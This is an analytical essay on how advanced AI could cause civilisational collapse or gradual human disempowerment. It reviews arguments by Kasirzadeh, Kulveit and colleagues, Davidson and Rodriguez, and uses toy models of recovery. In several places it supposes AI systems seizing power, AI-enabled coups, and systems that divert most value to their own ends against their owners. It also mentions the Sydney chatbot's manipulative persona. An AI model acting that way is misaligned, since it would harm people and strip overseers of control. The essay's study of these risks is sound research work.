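Elites could be insulated from the harm. Someone who can afford a private hospital has less reason to worry when the public one shuts down, and someone in a gated community is safer from street violence. If those people hold most of the power, the response may be slow.

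Finally, shared knowledge could degrade. Disinformation leads people to believe false things and to distrust reliable sources. If AI is also changing society very quickly, people may not agree on what the problems are, let alone how to solve them.

**The total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.** Bales calls his arguments for this claim speculative. In one, AI gives a few people, companies or countries extreme power, and they use surveillance and autonomous weapons to keep it. In another, competition pushes everyone to hand decisions over to AI systems until people lose control, though society still functions. In the third, AI systems seize power themselves, which would be easier in a society that was already divided and had given them much authority. He adds that a weakened society could be more vulnerable to a pandemic or nuclear war.

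None of the three main routes is a collapse. A permanent dictatorship needs a state strong enough to control everybody, but most of the mechanisms above make states weaker. Bales recognises this tension and suggests that some states might weaken while others grow stronger, or that a weak state might fall to a coup and then become a strong dictatorship. Both are possible, but each adds a step to the path to permanent dictatorship.

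The third claim also drops the starting assumptions, since power cannot remain divided once it is extremely concentrated. This is legitimate because the assumptions describe only how the process begins.

Bales argues that this sequence is plausible, but says he has not shown it to be more likely than not. He compares his work to NASA's planning for ways a space mission could fail, which engineers study because failure is possible and serious, even if they expect the mission to succeed. But several claims can each be plausible and still be unlikely to all be true. If each of his three claims had an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three were true would be one in eight.

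### When a loop settles and when it runs away

Interacting harms are most dangerous when they form a loop. In an example from Bales, disinformation disrupts society and so increases unemployment, which alienates people and makes them more susceptible to disinformation. He points out that such loops are most worrying when the effect fades slowly with each round, or does not fade at all.

*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a gang taking over a city. It intimidates witnesses and bribes the police, and each success makes the gang harder to stop. The post distinguishes three capacities that a threat can damage: noticing a problem and working out a solution, carrying the solution out, and cooperating.

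A simple model with invented numbers shows when such a process settles and when it runs away. Let C be a society's capacity to respond, from 0 to 100. Each year new harms destroy s points of capacity, and the society repairs some of the damage:

C next year = C + C × (100 − C) ÷ 200 − s

The middle term is the repair. It is small when C is close to 100, because there is little to repair, and when C is close to 0, because there is little capacity left for repair. It is largest when C is 50, when the society regains 12.5 points a year.

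Suppose the harms destroy 8 points a year. When C is 80, the society repairs 80 × 20 ÷ 200 = 8 points, which exactly replaces the loss, so capacity settles there. Repair also equals 8 when C is 20, but this balance is unstable. A society slightly above 20 climbs back towards 80, and one slightly below 20 repairs less than it loses each year and ends up at zero. Greater annual losses bring the two points closer together:

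| Points lost each year | Capacity settles at | Point of no return | Single blow from which society can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80 | 20 | Anything under 60 points |
| 10.5 | 70 | 30 | Anything under 40 points |
| 12 | 60 | 40 | Anything under 20 points |
| 13 | Never settles | None, because capacity always falls | None |

When the annual loss rises from 8 to 12, the society's margin of safety falls by two-thirds, from 60 points to 20. Capacity falls by only a quarter, from 80 to 60, so the society might still seem to be coping.

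Suppose a single crisis destroys an extra 25 points. The society at 80 falls to 55 and recovers. The society at 60 falls to 35, which is below its point of no return. Its decline is hard to see at first, and its capacity is still just under 31 after five years. Then the losses speed up, and nothing is left after fourteen years. The same crisis ruins one society and not the other, as the accumulative hypothesis predicts. The ruined society also passes its point of no return long before it collapses, which is typical according to the forum post.

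Reform can still rescue the weaker society. If it becomes twice as effective at repairing damage, the capacity below which it cannot recover drops from 40 to about 14. It could make this change as late as eleven years after the crisis, when its capacity would be about 16, and still recover, but twelve years would be too late.

If the society loses 13 points each year, it can collapse without a special crisis. It can repair at most 12.5 points a year, so it declines every year wherever it starts.

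A real society does not have a single capacity score, and nobody knows where its thresholds are. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to model these feedbacks and check the results against historical data. They also do not know which early signs would show that a threshold is near. The model shows only that the accumulative hypothesis is coherent.

### Where the path could break

Here is one way to write down Kasirzadeh's scenario as a causal path, along with events that could interrupt it:

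| Link | In the scenario | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| The technology causes serious harms | Mass unemployment, deepfakes, surveillance | New jobs appear, or defences improve as fast as attacks |
| The harms weaken society's response | People distrust official information | AI makes public services more capable |
| Nobody repairs the weakness in time | Corporate resistance helps to block a basic income | Early harms prompt reform |
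| A shock exceeds what society can absorb | A cyberattack hits three continents | The shock comes earlier, or backup systems work |
| The damage spreads worldwide | Blackouts lead to economic crashes and wars | Some countries escape the worst and help others |
| Society never recovers | The collapse may be irreversible | Survivors rebuild |

Bales wants to understand how things could go severely wrong, so he deliberately leaves out many developments that could stop the harms from leading to collapse, such as AI helping defenders more than attackers or making governments more capable. He accepts that a full assessment would have to consider such benefits. Leaving them out is a reasonable way to study a failure, but it means that we cannot use his model to decide how likely the failure is.

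Harms can also work against each other. Bales gives the example of a dramatic AI accident that leads to careful regulation, which prevents other harms. Two of his mechanisms may conflict as well. In one, elites ignore the damage because it doesn't affect them, but in the other, unrest threatens to overthrow them, which would give them a strong reason to act.

Jedlička complains more broadly that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, considers only feedback that reinforces the danger. In their scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe without people noticing and organising meaningful opposition. He thinks this is implausible given how people have responded to earlier technologies. The criticism is slightly too strong, since Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and for a society's ability to correct itself. But she mostly describes that ability as declining, and says little about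 who might try to restore it.

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to explain why reform might come too late. Her example is a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held smaller and smaller cash reserves. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures did not spread or prompt stricter rules, even as the system became more fragile. If AI weakens society in the same hidden way, there may be no accident alarming enough to prompt a response before society reaches the threshold for collapse.

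She adds that each decision to use another AI system may bring an obvious benefit and very little extra risk. A regulator who considers these decisions one at a time might approve them all, even if the total risk is unacceptable.

This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that harm always leads to reform, but her example also shows the limits of the analogy. The warning came too late to prevent the crisis, but afterwards central banks made much more use of stress tests, which check whether banks could survive a sudden shock.

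Vredenburgh's commentary responds to a paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne on how humanity might survive AI. In their reply, the three argue that the speed of a catastrophe does not determine its outcome. A sudden nuclear war could leave survivors in permanent poverty, and AI systems could gather power slowly and then kill everyone at once. So an accumulative path need not end in the social collapse that Kasirzadeh describes. They also think their model can include slow catastrophes, because it covers a long period.

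In the same set of replies, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that unrest over automation would lead to a lasting ban on AI. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery in England, and such protests usually seem to cause only temporary delays. One exception is a New Jersey law, inspired by worries about automation, that still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. This record counts against the idea that opposition will stop AI, but it is weaker evidence against reform, because people can reduce a technology's harms without banning it.

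The last link, from a severe collapse to a permanent one, is the least supported. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid became a global emergency. Interconnection explains why a collapse might spread everywhere, but not why nobody would recover. It also helps countries share food, vaccines and knowledge.

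The model above has the same gap. A society that reaches zero stays there only because the formula makes repair depend on existing capacity. If even a little capacity survives and the harms stop, the society eventually returns to 100. Some of the harms would probably stop, since AI-driven cyberattacks and deepfakes depend on electricity, computers and networks that a deep enough collapse would shut down. An engineered disease that had already escaped could keep spreading without them.

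Anyone arguing that collapse would be permanent therefore has to identify what would keep the survivors from rebuilding. It is easier to see why extreme concentration of power could be permanent, because rulers could use surveillance and autonomous weapons against anyone who tried to remove them, but a society that can keep those systems running has not collapsed.

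## Tracing how people could lose influence without a collapse

People could also lose control of their future while power stations keep running, shops stay full and elections take place on time. What most people want would have less and less effect on what happens. Kulveit and colleagues fear this gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if no AI system tried to seize power.

### The argument in four premises

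Jan Kulveit gives a short version of the argument in a post called *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. Social systems serve people mostly because people are extremely useful to them, so once human thinking stops being useful, we should expect those systems to serve people less. The full paper by Kulveit and colleagues makes six claims, which reduce to four premises:

1. Institutions have served people partly because they needed people's labour, taxes, consent and participation.
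2. AI could replace people in these roles, which would remove the need.
3. Competition punishes companies and countries that keep people in roles AI performs better.
4. Past some point the loss is irreversible, because people would need the influence they have lost in order to win it back.

If all four are true, humanity permanently loses the ability to direct its own future, and Kulveit and colleagues think it could eventually die out.

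The first premise depends on the difference between explicit control, such as voting, strikes and boycotts, and implicit control, which comes from being needed. Implicit control is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. Suppose a government can spend £100 on a child's schooling and expects the child to pay £150 more in tax as an adult. Even a government that cared nothing for children would fund the schooling. If AI takes over most work and the extra tax falls to £15, the funding depends on the government's goodwill or its fear of the parents' votes.

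David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, thinks explicit control is weak. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he says North Koreans would have replaced their form of government long ago if they had almost any say in it. He thinks Western states have treated their citizens well over the past two or three centuries because they needed them, and because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth.

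But North Korea's government also needs its people's labour, and slaveholders needed the labour of the people they enslaved, so being needed is not enough to ensure good treatment. It may only limit how badly people are treated, since a ruler who starves the whole workforce soon loses the labour he depends on. This weaker version of the premise is more plausible, and it still means that AI could remove an important protection by making people's labour unnecessary.

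### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of GDP for more than a century. The economy is therefore mostly people making things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues use the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because they want to earn a living, and customers can pay for it because they do useful work too. If AI does the work, workers by default stop earning money, and they also lose their influence as customers.

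Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other jobs. AI might compete at nearly every cognitive task, which would leave people with far fewer jobs to move to. Economists often reply that there is no fixed amount of work, and that even someone who is worse than a machine at everything can be worth employing at some wage. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but answers that hiring people has other costs, such as supervision and mistakes, which may exceed the value of their work. For the same reason, employers would not want to hire 12-year-olds even for a dollar an hour.

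Several pressures would speed up the change. A company can copy an AI system far faster than it can train a person, and the system can work all night. Employers who hire people must also meet minimum wage and safety rules and make social security payments, but they have few equivalent costs when they use AI. Students may then stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which would leave employers with fewer skilled people and more reason to use AI.

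Rising pay would not prove that workers were safe. In a simple model in the paper, wages grow at first and then collapse before AI has automated every task.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. The relative case is the boom described earlier, in which people stay rich but lose economic influence. Suppose people direct 95% of all spending and AI systems direct 5%. If people's spending grows by 2% a year and the AI systems' spending grows by 20%, then after 30 years people spend 81% more than at the start but direct less than 13% of the total. In the absolute case, people struggle to afford necessities, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy or because suppliers no longer find it worthwhile to make things for human customers.

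### Culture

The paper treats culture as a kind of evolution in which ideas and habits compete to spread. Until now they have needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as rejecting both violence and sex. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them on, a harmful idea could spread even if it ruined its human followers.

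A cultural pattern has already spread partly through machines, on a small scale. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative personality called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the harm was small.

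People could lose influence over culture without human art dying out. One comparison is with many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states.

Tom Davidson, who also studies AI-enabled coups, doubts that culture would escape human control so easily. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that people with money would still decide which culture to pay for. He also argues that people addicted to harmful content would visibly do badly and lose status, and that others would copy those who were flourishing. Kulveit replies that culture shapes what customers want. He points to anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan that influence right-wing debate in the United States, although their owners have almost no economic power. Davidson answers that humans would own the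 AI systems that produce the culture.

Kulveit is right that money and cultural influence do not always go together. But his example shows people influencing other people, and it does not establish how often ideas that harm nearly everyone would prevail.

### The state

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly to argue that this need helped make states more responsive. A country that wanted skilled workers had a reason to build schools, and one that wanted a motivated army had a reason to extend political rights.

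AI could weaken each of these connections. A government that taxes AI profits depends less on its citizens' earnings. Police and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, partly because they come from the same population, but an automated force might not refuse. Judges and officials use discretion when they apply the law, but AI systems might draft laws so complicated that nobody could follow them without AI help.

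The results could look like good government, with less crime and petty corruption and better public services. Politicians would still formally make the decisions, but they might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing laws mean.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that democracies already cannot hold economic power to account, so expecting them to control the power of AI companies and of AI itself is "simply delusional". This goes too far, since democracies have taxed and regulated companies, sometimes heavily. If the claim were true, it would also complicate the idea of disempowerment, because voters would have less influence left to lose.

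### How one loss weakens the other checks

These systems can correct each other, as when states regulate markets or public opinion influences states. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also carry harmful influence. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes.

They also argue that a remedy in one system can put more strain on another. If most people lose their wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. If the state tries to protect people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read and hear. If voters get more direct power over the state, whoever shapes their opinions also gains power.

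Davidson asks why the three systems would not keep each other working well, given that they start out working fairly well. This is a strong objection, because connections between systems can reinforce good outcomes as easily as bad ones. The paper's best answer is that competition pushes all three in the same direction, because companies, governments and media producers all gain an advantage by replacing people. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise.

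Competition is easier to manage within a country than between countries. If checking AI decisions costs a company 3% of its revenue, it may lose customers to a rival that skips the checks, but a law requiring every company to check removes that disadvantage. No authority can impose the same rule on every country. A country that gives up some of the benefits of AI to keep its people in charge may fall behind one that does not, which is why Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as a stopgap.

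### What oil states can and cannot show

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already live mainly on income from natural resources instead of taxes on their people's work. Many of them do worse for ordinary citizens than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI able to replace human labour would give powerful companies and governments similar incentives, because they would earn their money from AI and investing in people would no longer be profitable.

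The comparison is most useful for explaining incentives. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil. They also suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If rich countries came to rely on AI companies as much as these two rely on oil, that would be a sign that the resource curse was taking hold.

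But similar incentives can lead to very different results. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people still live in abject poverty. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which uses rentier states to argue for taxing AI early, claims that most people in Oman live in abject poverty too, which is hard to reconcile with such a large improvement in public health.

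The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute the difference to the threats rulers face. An autocrat who fears a revolt has a reason to pay for welfare, even if welfare brings in no revenue. Drago and Laine reply that a regime could later return to repression, and that AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones might make revolt hopeless. Their reply is plausible, but it changes the argument, because the danger would then come from rulers no longer fearing their people as well as no longer needing their work.

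Norway is the most encouraging case. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and its people have benefited from it. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials and a working legal system when it found oil. Today's established democracies would also have their institutions in place before AI could replace most workers. However, Norway still needs its people to work and gets most of its government revenue from sources other than oil, so its experience doesn't show what happens when a state hardly needs its people.

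Drago and Laine contrast Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has huge mineral wealth and widespread extreme poverty. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that the countries differ in too many other ways for the contrast to prove anything about institutions. The objection is fair, since Congo has suffered long conflicts and its often-quoted $24 trillion in minerals is still in the ground.

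AI also differs from oil in ways that could make matters worse. Oil runs out, which gives governments a long-term reason to develop other industries, and even an oil state needs human soldiers and officials. Advanced AI might remove both restraints. But oil states do not show humanity as a whole losing control, since their rulers usually have plenty of control.

### Power in the hands of a few

This suggests a variant in which most people lose their influence to other people. *New 80k problem profile*, researcher Rose Hadshar's summary of her own longer article, describes how automation could cause this. Automation would reduce the value of human labour, let small groups command large AI workforces, and perhaps give one developer a huge lead over everyone else.

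Elections might continue even as people lose influence. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future America in which the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins, and voters go along with it because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.

Power is already unequal. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, notes that the three richest men in the world are worth over $1 trillion, and that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But she adds that global income inequality is falling and that power is still widely distributed in many respects. For power to become extremely concentrated, AI would have to reverse some trends as well as reinforce others.

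A small group could also take power suddenly. According to *AI-enabled coups*, even dictators today rely on soldiers, civil servants and other people to keep them in power. Advanced AI could do much of that work, so a plotter would need fewer supporters. The report argues that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and that a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

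Gradual disempowerment differs from a coup in that no one has to seize power deliberately. Davidson describes an intermediate case, in which elites let markets and competition take their course and end up as the only people with influence. Duvenaud expects a mixture of gradual disempowerment and a coup. Ordinary people might first lose their connections to the state, and something like a coup could follow once AI had taken over much of the military.

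### Could the owners lose control too?

Davidson thinks the case for everyone losing control is much weaker than the case for most people losing it. If human labour becomes worthless and AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems did earn wages, competition between them might push those wages down to the cost of the computers they run on, and governments could tax what they earned.

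In the earlier example, the AI systems' spending grew ten times as fast as people's. This difference shows a loss of human influence only if the systems stop acting for their owners. If people own the systems and the systems do what their owners want, people control that spending too.

Kulveit answers that legal ownership and real control can separate. Britain's tax authority, for example, is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has almost no say over the money. One commenter objected that English kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and a revolution deposed his son James II. This makes the monarchy a poor model for a process that nobody notices.

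The English aristocracy is a better example. Duvenaud, quoted at the top of Rob Wiblin's post about the interview, says that aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth it created. They lost influence without anyone taking their estates by force. But they lost it to other people, and for humanity as a whole to lose influence the same way, power would have to pass to AI systems or organisations that no human directs.

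Kulveit thinks governments could become such organisations. In his view, if a government's AI systems serve the president personally, the country is becoming a dictatorship, and both officials and citizens would resist. If the systems serve the state as an institution, every official might end up approving decisions that AI systems had already made. Davidson asks why the officials wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' goals.

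One possible reason is that they don't want to. Another of the paper's co-authors imagines people accepting a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years, and then their AI systems take over and do as they please. Anyone who accepted would gain an advantage now, which would pressure everyone else to accept too.

Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the argument. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and ideologies that taught people to approve of handing resources to AI. The scenario requires owners to use AI systems that give them a little of what they want and divert more than 99% of the value to the systems' own ends. He found this more convincing than he had expected. But he guesses that everyone losing power, even with a technical solution to AI alignment, is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration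 of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

The paper's case is therefore strongest for ordinary people, who could lose their influence as soon as owners and officials stop needing them. Owners and officials would lose theirs only if they gave up control, often against their own interests, of systems they built and could still change.

### Would people notice and act?

Davidson argues that a gradual process leaves time to respond. People will understand the problem much better once it has begun, and they will have powerful AI to help them. Only a few countries and companies would need to coordinate, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which usually makes cooperation easier.

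Jedlička goes further and suggests that people may respond before the harm arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers withdraw their money because they expect the bank to fail, and so make it fail. Similarly, if many workers expect AI to make them powerless, they might strike or vote for restrictions while they still can.

However, people may notice a problem and still be unable to fix it. The 80,000 Hours profile of gradual disempowerment describes a hypothetical company board that overrules its AI system and then sees the share price plummet because the system had the better business strategy. The directors know what is happening, but each attempt to take back control costs them money. Duvenaud makes the same point about the First World War, which people could see coming but failed to prevent. Agreement is also difficult when there is no obviously fair way to divide the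 benefits.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* adds that existing models assume society can still think clearly enough to respond. If AI-generated content had already damaged public understanding, people might argue about whether they were losing influence.

A general strike is a serious threat only while the economy needs workers. People therefore have a reason to act early, even though that is when the evidence is weakest and the benefits of AI are easiest to see.

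### Would AI advisers help?

An AI system that worked for an ordinary person could explain a complicated law, warn about a harmful policy and help organise a campaign. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, and the paper recommends developing AI delegates to represent people's interests.

He thinks good advice may not solve coordination problems, since everyone can receive the same warning and still wait for others to act. He also thinks governments might keep the best systems for themselves and leave citizens with a restricted version. Almost everyone agrees that AI should not help people build bombs, but a government might also forbid it to help them organise a very effective protest.

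People might also choose bad advisers. Political leaders often do today, and many users may prefer a flattering AI system to a truthful one. Davidson replies that at least some companies and their employees would have strong reasons to want truthful systems.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that AI advisers could weaken their users' influence as well as strengthen it. It does not treat following AI advice as a problem in itself. But according to the study, people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects the users' values less well, important work could drift away from what people want, even with a person involved at every stage.

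An adviser can tell people what is happening and what to ask for, but it can't give anyone else a reason to listen to them. People would still need votes, property, legal rights or some other source of bargaining power.

### Voters whom nobody needs

Welfare states seem to be a counterexample to the argument. Retired people do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and healthcare, and politicians are often afraid to cut either. Students and people too ill to work also receive support. People in all these groups keep the vote, and parties compete for their support.

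This counts against the strongest version of the first premise, that states look after people only because they need their labour. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and who would often have to support their own parents if the state did not. Most pensioners also paid taxes for decades. And the state still relies on human workers, soldiers and officials, who would be hard to govern if it abandoned their families. No democracy has yet had to protect a population in which hardly anyone was needed.

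Duvenaud thinks such a democracy would be unstable. If everyone lived on a basic income, the main way to get richer would be to persuade the government to pay your group more, so many citizens would become full-time activists. Politics would grow more bitter, and governments would have a reason to reduce the public's influence. But pensioners already have the time and motive to campaign for higher pensions, and this has not destroyed democracy. His prediction may be right for a country where everyone depends on the state, but he gives no example of this happening.

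### Can anyone measure it?

Attempts to formalise the argument are at an early stage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from AI with general capabilities, through the displacement of human labour, to a loss of autonomy. In its flowchart, people lose their jobs and then cannot afford basic necessities. This covers absolute disempowerment but not the case in which people lose influence while staying rich.

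*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes a scale for human agency, from 0 for no meaningful influence to 1 for strong influence. It treats the probability of permanently losing that influence as a separate quantity, which is useful because a society could have little influence today and still have a good chance of recovering it. But the scale doesn't show how influence is distributed, so a world in which everyone has some influence could get the same score as one in which a dozen people have nearly all of it.

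*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone. It suggests that methods like trend forecasting might eventually detect the process before its worst effects occur.

Kulveit and colleagues propose more specific measures, such as AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. All of these could rise for harmless reasons. If a company's AI makes every purchase exactly as the owners would wish, the owners have lost no influence, but the company would still score badly. Kulveit and colleagues say that how to distinguish helpful assistance from a real loss of influence is an unsolved research question.

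A more direct test would be to see what happens when people change their minds. If voters reject a policy or a board reverses a decision, researchers could record whether the outcome changes, how long that takes, and how much money and effort it requires. A rise in the money or effort required would be a warning even while the old procedures still worked.

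## Testing whether the damage would be permanent

Social disruption from technology is an existential threat only if the loss it causes is permanent. A society that has collapsed might rebuild, and people who have lost their influence might win it back.

Damage can count as permanent without lasting forever. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes a passage in which Ord says that an existential catastrophe need not last millions of years or be impossible to escape. The test is how the bad state is likely to end. The catastrophe is existential if, by that point, humanity would be much more likely to go extinct or collapse than to recover. If all of humanity's chances remain open, the bad period is "a dark age in our story, but not a true existential catastrophe".

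A small model makes this more precise. Suppose that in each century a fallen society has a chance r of recovering and a chance h of dying out, and otherwise stays as it is. Then:

chance of ever recovering = r ÷ (r + h)

If the chance of recovery per century (r) is 5% and the chance of extinction per century (h) is 0.1%, the society has a 98% chance of recovering, though it takes about 2,000 years on average. If r and h are both 5%, the bad state lasts only 1,000 years on average, but the chance of recovery falls to 50%. The length of a dark age is therefore a poor guide to whether the loss is permanent. We need to know what makes recovery possible and what could cause extinction in the meantime, and these differ between a collapse and a stable tyranny.

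### Would enough people survive a collapse?

Collapse is a rapid, lasting loss of a society's capacity to organise, produce and govern. Roman's *Theories and Models* gives a similar definition from the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who describes it as a rapid and significant loss of social and political complexity. Neither definition mentions deaths, and a state can break up while most of its people survive.

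Few people have studied what would follow a worldwide collapse. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* notes that no university has a department for the subject, and that governments have little reason to plan for a future in which their countries have probably ceased to exist. Rodriguez made one of the most detailed attempts, in an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum. She defines civilisational collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, water, power, transport and government, for more than six months. She then asks whether humanity would die out within about a generation:

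| Initial deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Much the same, perhaps with biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even before counting damage to infrastructure or the climate.

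Even if these verdicts are right, the losses could be horrifying. In the first case, Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere. If it did, she expects hunger and fighting over supplies to reduce the 4 billion survivors to 10 million to 100 million. The remaining food, fuel and tools might last from a year to a decade or more, giving people time to learn to farm and fish. Probably one to two billion people are subsistence farmers today.

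Rodriguez also argues that perhaps 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes, could repopulate the Earth. Suppose the 800,000 survivors in the third case live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If the survivors instead live in 80 groups of 10,000, that chance rises to 45%. But Rodriguez thinks 99% is too pessimistic for a group that large, and if each group has a 90% chance of dying out, the chance that all 80 do is about 1 in 5,000.

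The assumption of independence matters a great deal here. Let q be the chance that a single cause kills every group, p the chance that a group dies out for its own reasons, and n the number of groups:

chance of extinction = q + (1 − q) × pⁿ

If q is 5%, the chance of extinction is at least 5%, no matter how many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges that her calculations understate the risk if the groups' fates are linked, such as by a nuclear winter or widespread distrust. She spent ten hours or less on each part of the essay and calls it a first step.

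Commenters on the essay disagree with her in both directions. One thinks losing half the population could not cause a collapse by itself, because half as many people need half as much food and the survivors could keep the best farmland, oil wells and power stations running. Another replies that workers might stay home for fear of infection, so essential systems could fail even with enough people alive to run them. If fear limited cooperation to groups of about 100, survivors might have to hunt and gather. The two mostly disagree about whether people would keep cooperating, so even physical survival depends partly on institutions.

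### Could the survivors rebuild?

Rodriguez does not estimate the chance that survivors would remain stuck at a low level of technology, so that question requires separate evidence. Haydn Belfield's chapter "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk" links these three subjects. It appears in *How Worlds Collapse*, a collection on societies that fell or overcame disaster.

Food is probably the easiest requirement to meet. Rodriguez cites estimates that the Earth could support as many as three billion people through advanced subsistence farming, compared with about 10 million hunter-gatherers. She expects the extreme cold after a nuclear war or an asteroid strike to last ten years at most. Some regions, such as Australia and New Zealand, might be able to grow crops throughout.

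It is harder to judge whether survivors would know enough to recover. More than 100 men on the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where Inuit communities lived well, because the men did not know how to hunt there. Rodriguez argues that survivors of a modern collapse would have libraries. She checked a popular survival guide for the skills that lost explorers had lacked and found nearly all of them. This is encouraging for the first few years, but a survival guide does not teach people to run a fertiliser plant. Teams of specialists hold much industrial knowledge and have never written all of it down.

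Survivors should have plenty of tools and metals, since they could reuse what earlier generations left behind. Energy is a more serious problem, because the first industrial economies relied on easily reached coal, and Britain has used up much of its own. Large deposits near the surface remain in other countries, and a smaller population would have more fuel per person. Survivors could also use charcoal and water power, though no society has industrialised on these alone. A shortage of fuel might delay recovery by centuries, but the loss would be permanent only if something destroyed the survivors in the meantime.

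The original danger could kill groups of survivors that had no contact with one another if it persisted without working computers. An engineered virus, for example, might persist in animals. One of Rodriguez's commenters thinks most of the extinction risk from war comes from possible future arsenals, with millions of nuclear weapons and billions of drones that hunt down survivors. Such weapons would also kill people across separate groups.

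Another commenter points out that a group of survivors could regain access to weapons of mass destruction before anyone restored treaties, military discipline or ordinary policing. A partial collapse could then be riskier than a complete one, because more of the weapons would still work.

Suppose each rebuilt society has a 50% chance of getting past the technology that destroyed the last one, and each failure has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Humanity would then have a 91% chance of eventually getting through. If each society's chance were only 5%, humanity's would fall to 34%. Much would depend on whether the survivors understood what had gone wrong and built better institutions the second time.

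### Recoveries from past disasters

The Black Death cut England's population from about 4.8 million in 1348 to 2.6 million in 1351, according to estimates by the economic historians Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues in *British Economic Growth* (2015). The plague kept returning, and by 1450 the population was down to about 1.9 million. It did not pass its 1348 level until the seventeenth century.

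Yet English society did not collapse. Labour became scarce, so surviving workers could demand higher pay. Parliament tried to hold wages at their old level with the Statute of Labourers of 1351, but real wages rose greatly over the following century. As one of Rodriguez's commenters notes, the plague did not cause a breakdown in food production per person.

The Black Death shows that a society can lose half its people, suffer repeated outbreaks and still recover. It is weaker evidence about recovery from a modern disaster, because the plague left fields, buildings and tools intact, and most English people lived in the countryside, knew how to farm and did not depend on a power grid.

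Greece fared worse around 1200 BCE, when its palace states fell and people stopped using the script in which palace officials had kept their accounts. The Greeks began writing again roughly four centuries later, with an alphabet they adapted from the Phoenicians. They recovered literacy partly because other societies still had it.

Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) compares collapses across some 5,000 years and argues that they were often good for ordinary people. Many of the fallen states had depended on food and labour taken from their subjects. After the western Roman Empire fell, skeletons suggest that people in parts of its former territory grew taller. Kemp's chapter in *How Worlds Collapse* also links inequality and extractive rule to fragility.

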